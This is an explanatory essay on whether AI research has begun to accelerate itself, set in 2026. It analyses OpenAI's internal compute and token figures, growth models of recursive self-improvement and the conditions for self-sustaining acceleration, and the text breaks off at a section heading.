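# Is AI research feeding on itself? How to judge from figures on compute, tokens and researcher output

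## The question and the figures that raise it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and find faults. Each new model tends to do this work better than the last, so improvements in AI help produce further improvements. Writers have speculated since the 1960s that such a feedback loop could lead machines to improve machines faster and faster. For most of that time there was nothing to measure, but in 2026 the companies have published many figures.

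OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reported that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Internal token use by agents had grown about 22-fold over the same period.

Compute is computing power, and research compute is the part a company uses to develop models rather than serve customers. Inference means running a finished model (training is the other big use of compute). An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again. So "internal coding inference" is the computing power OpenAI uses to run its own models as coding agents for its own staff. A token is the industry's unit for counting text, roughly a short word or part of one, and a token count measures how much the models read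 and wrote.

OpenAI did not quite claim that AI research has started to feed on itself, though a reader may well conclude this from a 100-fold rise in half a year. It put the two numbers under the heading "GPT‑5.6 accelerates OpenAI", but then warned that such adoption metrics "do not measure research progress on their own". The numbers also come from the company that sells the agents. The Next Web made the same complaint about another set of OpenAI's adoption figures in *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. The numbers leave open whether AI now speeds up AI research enough for the speedup to sustain itself.

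### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. It first learns to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then is trained further to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). Most of the research happens before and around that training run. *Research acceleration* (2026), a later post by OpenAI, describes the steps. Researchers come up with an improvement, write tests to show whether it works, and build the software to try it at scale. They watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training. Successful ideas go into the core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

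OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme borrowed from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It divides AI research and development (AI R&D) into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses only two categories, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and picking the next idea to try.

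This work uses five inputs: people, experimental compute, training compute, data and, more recently, inference for agents. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that never become a released model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that these runs often take a large part of a company's computing power. Training compute is used for the core run, and data is the material the model learns from. OpenAI's 100-fold figure describes only inference for agents.

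AI research produces both models and knowledge of how to train them with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this knowledge, and it rises when a given capability takes less training compute to reach. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, on text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This completes a loop in which better methods and training compute yield a more capable model, which then helps researchers find better methods.

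Three more measures come up often. Uplift is a researcher's output with AI divided by their output without it, so an uplift of 2 means twice the output. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's capability, and it combines many standard tests. Todd counts 37 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A model's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled human needs to do it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024 and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later.

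Uplift describes researchers, while the ECI and the time horizon describe models. A company's researchers can get a large uplift while its models keep improving at the old rate.

### Four claims that people run together

Much of the argument about these numbers goes wrong because people slide between claims of very different strength:

1. AI helps AI research. Researchers use it in their work and get something out of it.
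2. AI speeds up AI progress. Models improve sooner than they would have if the researchers had worked without AI.
3. The speed-up sustains itself. Progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no staff and no computing power.
4. AI does the research alone. A system designs and trains its successor with no human involved.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI helps AI research, but this is a weak claim, since most technologies help to make their successors. Engineers design computer chips on computers, for example.

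Showing that AI speeds up AI progress requires comparing what AI companies achieved with what they would have achieved over the same months without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Those companies were also hiring people and buying chips, which would have led to progress anyway. And AI may help with steps that were not slowing progress.

Another claim is that the speed-up sustains itself. This requires the improvements from faster research to make the next round faster again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to accelerate progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", meaning inputs from outside the loop such as human labour and training compute. If AI doubled the pace of research only once, progress would continue at twice the old rate, which would be an enormous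 change but would not compound.

Having AI do all the research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. If a laboratory replaced every researcher with AI of equal skill, progress would still slow down if each discovery were harder than the last and the AI improved too slowly to make up for it. Self-sustaining acceleration does not require full automation either, because the definition requires only that the number of people not grow. A laboratory could keep its staff at a thousand researchers for years and still accelerate, provided the AI working with them improved fast enough.

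### One phrase for all of them

This subject is usually called "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but people have used the term for nearly everything on the list. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog, defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors", which is the claim that AI helps. Anthropic reserves the term for "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which is AI working alone, and adds "We are not there yet". Two of the economists behind the September paper surveyed the conflicting uses in a note for METR. They found that Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and others used the term for any feedback at all, while Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, kept it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises.

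Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement from a "prosaic" one in a passage quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026). In the maximalist version, AI designs its successor autonomously. The prosaic version is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves". "Compounding" could mean that productivity gains accumulate or that they cause further gains, and only in the second case would the speedup sustain itself.

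This confusion can make compatible statements look contradictory. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* makes clear that Amodei did not mean the fully autonomous form, so his statement does not contradict the June text.

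The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* introduced an essay by Dean Ball with the line "The intelligence explosion has begun: AI is meaningfully accelerating its own development." The claim that an intelligence explosion has begun is far bigger than the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI has an "RSI Index", a set of tests built on research tasks, on which the top GPT-5.6 model scored 57.9 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The index measures ability at certain tasks, and a company's score could rise for a long time without its research going any faster.

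Technical papers use the term "self-improvement" just as loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 of them and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate "fundamentally different ambitions". A system that revises its own answer before showing it to a user and a system that carries out AI research can both be called self-improving. The economists at METR gave up on recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is, which seems sensible.

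### Where the idea comes from

The classic version of the idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised, and may have coined, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" when writing about a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself.

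Good's "unquestionably" depends on a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues object that better designers need not produce an explosion, which is only one of several possible outcomes. Each machine may design a better one, but the improvements can still get smaller or slower because ideas become harder to find or because something other than intelligence, such as compute, is in short supply. These economists also give "intelligence explosion" a strict mathematical meaning, capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a much stronger condition than self-sustaining acceleration.

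### Who believes what in 2026

Some of the strongest statements come from people who run the laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI research to be automated. "The core challenge of automating AI research is not 'getting there'", he wrote in an essay quoted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). He sees the challenge as keeping people part of the process, and he too hopes for voluntary slowdowns.

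In *Automating AI Research*, Clark estimated a chance of 60 percent or more that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. He called this a reluctant view. He conceded that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it may not have to, since most progress comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Clark, Amodei and Pachocki all work for companies that stand to gain financially if people believe their models are powerful. But Amodei and Pachocki can see internal data that outsiders cannot, and Clark says he reasoned mainly from public evidence that anyone can check.

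Lambert is the most useful of the sceptics because he grants so much. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepted that models are becoming core to developing new models and that engineering is being transformed. He still expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He argues that friction will slow it because agents are good at improving one narrow measure while the best researchers juggle many, thousands of near-identical agents come up with the same ideas, and people will keep rationing compute. He had made a similar case in 2025, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, against AI 2027, a forecast in which automated research speeds up many times over. The technologist and author Ramez Naam and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are also sceptics.

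Clark and Lambert disagree less directly than they seem to. They do disagree outright about whether AI will soon take over the jobs of top researchers, which Lambert doubts. But Clark's 60 percent is about AI working alone, while Lambert mainly predicts the shape of the curve. The curve could still be close to a straight line even if a model trained its successor unaided in 2028.

Cunningham and fellow economists roughly calculate that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening. In their METR note, two of them add that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Todd similarly concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

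These people mostly disagree about quantities, and the order in which one examines them matters. The first step is to establish how strong the feedback must be for the acceleration to sustain itself, because someone who starts from the 100-fold figure will find it large enough to prove nearly anything. One can then ask what each company figure on compute, tokens or researcher output counts, and what else might have raised it. The next step is to identify the bottlenecks, which are the parts of the work that AI does not speed up. After that, it makes sense to check whether models have in fact been improving faster. The calculation comes last, using whichever numbers have passed these checks.

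## What must hold for the loop to compound

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback must be for acceleration to sustain itself. They start with a model of innovation that predates modern AI and add AI to it piece by piece.

### Jones's model of ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. In it, the progress researchers make in a year depends on how many of them there are and on what people have already discovered. For AI, the stock of past discoveries is algorithmic efficiency, A. If L is the number of researchers, the model is

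Ȧ = δ × L^p × A^s

Here Ȧ ("A-dot") is the amount added to A per year, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponents p and s are elasticities, which means each is the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If p is 0.7, one percent more researchers make about 0.7 percent more progress that year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay from the research group Forethought, gives the usual reason why p is at most 1, which is that people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate each other's work and need coordinating.

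The exponent s measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Past ideas can help, because some become tools, or hurt, because the easy discoveries are gone. If s is 0.5, then when efficiency doubles, researchers add 41 percent more efficiency per year, but to a base twice as large, so the growth rate, Ȧ/A, falls.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth speeds up only if s is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found s to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also put it below 1. These industries kept growing at a steady rate because they kept adding researchers. Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, and with it the number of people who have ideas.

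### Adding AI to the model

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability (C) to the model and hold training compute fixed for now. This creates a second loop, from efficiency to capability and back.

Elasticities along a loop multiply. Say a one percent rise in efficiency raises capability by two percent, and each percent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 percent. Then one percent more efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.6 percent through AI. Past ideas also have their direct effect, s, so the total elasticity is the sum of the two. If a is the response of discovery to capability and b is the response of capability to efficiency, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

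s + a × b > 1

With s at 0.3, the total in this made-up example is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and growth slows down. If each percent of capability raised discovery by 0.4 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. A modest change in one elasticity can therefore move a company from slowing growth to accelerating growth, although its researchers might not notice the shift when it happens.

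The growth rate is proportional to A^(total elasticity − 1). The table shows the result for three cases, with staff and compute fixed and the total elasticity constant.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after efficiency rises tenfold | Second doubling of efficiency, if the first took 12 months | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% of its starting value | 13.8 months | 20.9 months |
| 1.0 | 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
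| 1.2 | 158% | 10.4 months | 6.9 months |

Efficiency keeps rising in all three cases. At 0.8 its growth rate gradually falls toward zero, at exactly 1.0 the rate stays constant, which makes growth exponential, and at 1.2 the rate rises. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* expresses the same test in terms of time, with progress accelerating only if each doubling takes less time than the previous one.

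### Three factors to measure

The condition is hard to check in this form because nobody knows how human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute combine to produce discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues get round this by bundling all of them into one quantity, research effort, R. Capability then affects discovery by raising research effort. If p is now the response of discovery to research effort and q is the response of research effort to capability, the condition becomes s + p × q × b > 1. Subtract s from both sides and divide by 1 − s, and three factors remain:

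[p / (1 − s)] × q × b > 1

The product on the left is the loop strength. If s is below 1, the loop strength crosses 1 at the same point as the total elasticity, but elsewhere the two differ. In the example with a total elasticity of 0.9, the loop strength is 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 0.86.

The return to research, p / (1 − s), is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. It reflects both the duplication of work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so one can estimate it from historical growth rates without knowing p and s separately. This method requires steady growth, which a strong feedback loop would disrupt. It also assumes that work by AI agents builds on past ideas in the same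 way as work by people.

The response of research effort to capability, q, is the least certain of the three. It measures how much more research a company gets done when its models become slightly better. The loop depends on this increase rather than on uplift, which can be large even when the next model adds very little to it.

Researchers can more easily estimate b, the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, if better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable. A method that halves the compute a model needs would then raise capability as much as doubling the compute, and researchers have measured the effect of compute many times. The estimate is less reliable if new methods mainly help very large training runs.

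Capability has no natural unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress is roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale does not affect the condition, because a new scale that doubles the response of capability to efficiency also halves the response of research effort to capability, leaving their product unchanged. Algorithmic efficiency does have a natural unit, the compute it saves, which is a good reason to state the condition in terms of efficiency rather than a test score.

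But efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, for example if models approached a limit that no algorithm could raise. For capability to accelerate too, the effect of efficiency on capability must not shrink too quickly as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect has been roughly constant, because capability has risen by a fairly even amount each time compute has multiplied by a given factor.

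### What full automation would change

Suppose AI agents do all of the research and are as good as the people they replace. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many agents on the same chips, assuming that efficiency improves in running models as well as in training them. One percent more efficiency then brings one percent more research effort, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and only the return to research is left.

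Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model of recursive self-improvement, in which a fully automated research loop accelerates only if the return to research is above 1. The return is above 1 if algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. If inputs have grown faster, the number of agents still grows, but new ideas get harder to find even faster, so the loop does not accelerate.

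The model leaves out factors that could make the loop stronger or weaker. It tracks only the number of agents, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls it a model of a "labour explosion". Agents could also use their time to make their successors more intelligent, which would strengthen the loop. But experimental compute stays fixed in the model, and more agents may have to queue for it.

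Even where the loop is too weak to sustain itself, automation can bring a large speed-up. Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year when it switches to AI agents that amount to ten times its old research staff. If the return to research is 0.7, with p at 0.7 and s at 0, growth jumps to about five times its old rate, since 10^0.7 is 5.0. Growth starts to slow straight away because the loop strength, also 0.7, is below 1, but efficiency still rises about 26-fold in the first year instead of threefold. Growth takes about 2.4 years to return to its old rate. By then efficiency has risen about 215-fold, compared with about 14-fold at the old pace.

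This speedup would seem substantial to people at the company, and for the first year it would be very hard to tell apart from self-sustaining acceleration. The difference might hardly matter for many practical purposes, such as whether governments have time to react, but it matters for what comes next. In this example the extra speed came from a single jump in research effort, and each further gain in efficiency takes longer to make up for the effort it required. Real companies introduce agents gradually, which would spread the jump over several years and could make it look like a steady acceleration.

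A loop strength below 1 also amplifies growth that comes from outside the loop. With a strength of 0.7, a one percent gain from hiring brings a further 0.7 percent through better AI, then 0.49 percent, and so on, for a total of about 3.3 percent. If a company keeps increasing its staff and computing power at a constant rate, its algorithms will eventually improve about 3.3 times as fast as they would have without the loop. Progress accelerates as it approaches that higher rate, but it would slow down again if the company stopped growing.

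### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

At a total elasticity of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13 percent less time than the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite within that time. This meets Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition of an intelligence explosion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this result depends heavily on the form of the equation, in which every improvement feeds back instantly. In reality, someone has to train a model, put it to work, wait for it to find something useful and build the result into the next model. The essay calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If a cycle always takes at least a month, a company completes at most twelve a year, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability can then grow faster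 than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any date.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 in which AI researchers run on computers and work at making computers faster. They double the speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Real trips round the loop would stop getting shorter long before that, because factories take time to make chips and training runs take time to finish. The essay concludes that a strong loop will by default produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which earlier modelling work treated as a curiosity.

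The generation time might even decide whether automation speeds up progress at all. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed …* thinks it "somewhat likely" that it would not. The commenter argues that today's models gain deep skills mainly in training, so an automated researcher could think very fast but would have to wait for the next version to acquire new deep skills. This would change if the models invented a faster way to learn, which an automated laboratory would work on, among other things. The objection is best read as a reason to track how long it takes to get from one model to a better one, which depends on more than the speed of the researchers.

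### When AI pays for its own computing power

The analysis so far assumes that compute is fixed. In practice, better AI earns money, which buys more chips for training, experiments and agents. This economic loop can operate across a whole economy or within a single company. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that it already operates within companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms.

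The loop's total strength is the sum of the contributions from each channel. If algorithms contribute 0.7, spending on training compute and data contributes 0.2, and spending on experiments and agents contributes another 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although no single channel would be enough. The channel through training compute and data does not need better algorithms, since a company can use revenue from its models to buy more chips and train a larger model with its existing methods.

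In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out a general theory covering many kinds of research and production. Using numbers based on trends in AI progress, they simulated an economy that fully automates software research and automates five percent of the work in other sectors. It reached a singularity (infinite growth in the equations) within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation spread quickly enough. The six years start from full automation of software research, so the result is not a forecast of when a singularity will happen. The date is also less meaningful if generation times cannot shrink to zero.

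Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of full automation, are more cautious. They find that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not cause one on its own. Fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically under a much wider range of assumptions.

The economic loop makes "outside inputs" harder to define. Growth in compute comes from inside this larger loop when a company buys chips with what its models earn, but mostly from outside when investors pay in the hope of future profits. Cunningham and colleagues say that investors pay for most of what the companies spend, so a company's progress could accelerate for years without its models earning enough to pay for it. Anyone who wants to know whether better algorithms alone can keep progress accelerating has to subtract the effect of growth in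 compute, whoever paid for it.

### Acceleration in only some skills

The algorithm loop needs AI to be good only at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into narrow skills, which help to improve algorithms, and broad skills, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow skills appear in the condition for efficiency to accelerate.

A narrow acceleration would probably show up first in work that a computer can check quickly. For example, an agent trying to speed up a program can time each version and keep the fastest. Much of mathematics and programming can be checked this way, so AI could improve very fast there while improving slowly at tasks like running a business, where the results of a decision take months to arrive and are hard to interpret. Broad skills would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them, and a shortage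 of suitable training data could prevent that.

The economists admit that their division is too simple. Programming is a narrow skill in their sense, but companies pay a lot for it, so even a narrow acceleration would affect the economy and bring in money for compute. Narrow progress might also lead to broader progress. An agent that optimises training methods to raise a benchmark score could come across a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

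### Growth spurts

Self-sustaining acceleration can also stop. The elasticities describe how the loop responds now, and they may fall as the loop continues. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. They call acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI halves the compute that process uses, the total falls from 100 units to 75. Two more halvings bring the total to 62.5 and then 56.25. Overall efficiency rises by 33 percent, then 20 percent, then 11 percent. Even if each halving came twice as fast as the one before, the total could never fall below 50 units, so training could become at most twice as efficient. Efficiency growth would pick up again only if AI started to improve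 the other process too.

There can also be a limit to how far a process can improve. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they use half of the chip's theoretical capacity, human or AI researchers can make them at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still be far from their limits.

So it matters which improvements AI is finding. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where checking is cheap, such as in making finished models run more efficiently. They expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where a proper test may need an expensive training run. A company could report a string of impressive savings from the first kind of work just before a spurt ends. It is unclear whether AI is about to enter such a spurt or something longer. In their note for METR, two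 of the economists consider why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute and overly specialised skills. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

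## How to read a rise in internal compute

OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. It almost certainly started far lower, because using all of the research compute for coding agents would leave none for experiments or training. If the share was 5 percent in July, it was 0.05 percent six months earlier.

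For the same reason, the rise cannot go on for long. From 5 percent, the agents' share can grow at most another 20-fold, and from 20 percent at most fivefold. It could grow 100-fold again only if it is still at 1 percent or below, and from 1 percent that would take it to 100 percent. OpenAI has not published the share at either the start or the end of the 100-fold rise. With either one, readers could calculate the other.

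### Share and level

The computing power the agents use also depends on total research compute, which has been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. Research took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and roughly half of its compute in 2025, with the rest of the 2025 compute used to serve customers. Together, these estimates imply that research compute roughly tripled in 2025.

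The world's stock of AI chips has been growing at a similar rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI had earlier found that computing power from Nvidia chips alone doubled every ten months. A single laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the laboratory takes a larger share, because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

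At 3.3-fold a year, a stock of chips grows about 1.8-fold in six months. If OpenAI's research compute grew that much in the first half of 2026, the computing power behind its coding agents grew about 180-fold. The extra factor of 1.8 over the published figure came from getting more chips, which a company can do with investors' money whether or not its agents are any good.

Growth in total compute also makes it easier to give agents a larger share. Suppose their share of research compute rose from 0.2 to 20 percent while the total grew 1.8-fold. The share left for experiments and training would fall from 99.8 to 80 percent, but that work would still have about 44 percent more compute than before.

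### What a larger share adds to research effort

Research effort combines people, experimental compute and inference for agents. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard rule from growth accounting to work out how fast it grows:

growth in research effort = the sum, over all inputs, of (the input's share of spending × the input's growth)

An input can therefore grow enormously and add very little, if the company spends very little on it.

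The rule uses spending because nobody can directly observe how much each input contributes. A company that spends its budget well moves money between inputs until the last dollar buys the same amount of research effort whichever input it goes to. If one percent more of every input also gives one percent more effort, an input that takes 5 percent of spending supplies 5 percent of that gain, so its elasticity is 0.05. Companies do not spend perfectly, but their spending still shows what they believe each input is worth.

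For a change as large as 100-fold, growth has to be measured as the change in the natural logarithm, which is about 4.6. The share also changes a great deal over the period, so one can use the average of its first and last values, which is about 2.5 percent if the final share is 5 percent. Multiplying this average by 4.6 gives 0.116, which corresponds to about 12 percent more research effort.

But the agents' added compute came out of the rest of research compute. If all of the rest counts as experimental, its share fell from 99.95 to 95 percent, and the same rule puts the loss at about 0.05. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.067, or about 7 percent more effort. The table gives the results for three possible final shares, with total research compute held constant.

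| Final share of research compute | Starting share | Added research effort | Added effort after deducting compute withdrawn from experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | about 2% | about 1% |
| 5% | 0.05% | about 12% | about 7% |
| 20% | 0.2% | about 59% | about 30% |

This calculation only illustrates the size of the effect. Neither OpenAI nor Cunningham and colleagues have published it, and the three final shares are assumptions. A 100-fold rise could mean almost no extra research effort or a good deal of it, depending on a number OpenAI has not disclosed.

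The table also uses shares of compute where the rule calls for shares of spending, which includes researchers' pay. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, the 30 percent in the last row falls to about 19 percent. The true fraction is hard to find. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

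For comparison, suppose total research compute grows 1.8-fold while the number of staff stays the same and staff still account for a third of spending. The rule then gives about 48 percent more research effort from the extra chips alone, which is more than twice what the shift to agents adds, even with a final share of 20 percent.

Averaging the first and last shares gives a high estimate when an input starts from almost nothing. Updating the share continuously as it rises would instead give 5 percent in the middle row before the deduction and zero after it. The result is zero because moving a dollar from one use to another adds no research if it buys the same amount in both.

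A company would presumably move compute to agents because the agents had improved, but the table leaves out gains in model quality. If agents stayed at 5 percent of spending but did twice as much useful work per unit of compute, research effort would rise by about 3.5 percent. At 20 percent of spending, the same doubling would raise it by about 15 percent. These gains matter more to a feedback loop than the reallocation does, because they come from better models.

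### Where research compute goes

A breakdown of a lab's compute would help show which row of the table is closest to the truth. The best public one for OpenAI covers 2024, before agents used much of the company's compute. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference for customers. The research figure depends on a guess about how the company spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI also estimated that the final training runs of released models cost only about $500 million, so most of the money labelled "training" paid for something else.

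*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) checks whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. Final training runs made up 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

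These figures are shares of spending, not of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy less computation. Denain and Wu also warn of wide error bars, and the figures cover only three companies.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gave a much lower estimate, putting the compute for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times the compute for its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run would be about 45 percent of the total. But this older estimate covers the development of particular models, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research compute, so the two are not directly comparable.

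At the 2024 proportions, a 5 percent share for coding agents would be about half the share for final training runs, and a 20 percent share would be about twice as large. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's research compute spending was heading for about $9 billion in 2025, and 5 percent of that would be about $450 million. None of these breakdowns has a separate line for coding agents. In their survey of the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on inference as a share of research spending. They assume it is still low compared with staff and experiments, which would make the upper rows of the table more likely to apply.

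Outsiders often have very little data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined whether researchers' labour can replace experiments. It used one reported ratio of research to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed this ratio held for every company and year.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists the distribution of compute as one of the measures that companies could track fairly easily. It also proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is the share of the budget spent on things other than people. These shares would be far more useful than another growth multiple. A company that does not want competitors to see them could report them to a government in confidence, and the government could publish totals for the industry.

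### Other reasons for the rise

People starting to use a new tool could account for most of a 100-fold rise. OpenAI says its median researcher, ranked by agent use, made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026 but used them daily by mid-August. If the number of regular users grows fivefold and each gives the agents 20 times as much work, total use grows 100-fold. This kind of growth is fastest at the beginning and slows once everyone has the tool.

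Researchers start using agents when the agents become good enough to be worth the trouble, so a single improvement past that threshold could produce the whole rise. In a compounding loop, each further improvement in the models must keep adding to research effort. The share would be better evidence of such a loop if it kept climbing after nearly every researcher used agents daily. At least half of OpenAI's researchers did so by August, so figures for the months since then would be more informative than those from July.

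Larger models could also have raised the share, because they need more compute for each token. OpenAI's agent tokens grew only about 22-fold over the same six months, so compute per token may have risen several-fold. Another possible reason tokens grew less than compute is that the token figure includes teams outside research, which increased their use of agents more slowly than researchers did. More efficient software tends to lower the share. OpenAI has found ways to get more output from the same hardware, so the agents' compute could grow more slowly than the work they do.

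Models can also spend longer on each task. GPT‑5.6 has a setting called "max", which gives it more time to reason and check its work, and one called "ultra", which by default runs four agents in parallel. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, OpenAI reports 88.8 percent for the flagship model and 91.9 percent with ultra. A few points may be worth the extra compute if the problem is important, but compute use can clearly rise much faster than results. These settings arrived with GPT‑5.6, so they explain at most the last part of the rise, though earlier models could also use more compute by reasoning for longer.

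Adding chips would not raise coding agents' share of research compute if the company divided them in the same proportions as before, but it does make the share easier to raise. If research compute grew 1.8-fold and OpenAI gave all the new chips to coding agents, their share could go from almost nothing to 44 percent without anyone giving up an experiment. OpenAI probably did nothing so extreme, but a fast-growing company can greatly change how it divides its compute without cutting anyone's allocation.

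Internal compute can also rise because staff are enthusiastic about agents. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) mentions "tokenmaxxing" engineers who spend hundreds of dollars a day running fleets of coding agents. Employees who do not pay for their agents have little reason to stop when the next task is no longer worth its cost. A company that sells agents also has other reasons to use them heavily, such as testing its product. Enthusiasm could explain generous budgets for some time, though it is harder to sustain when other teams want the same chips.

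### What a shortage of compute reveals

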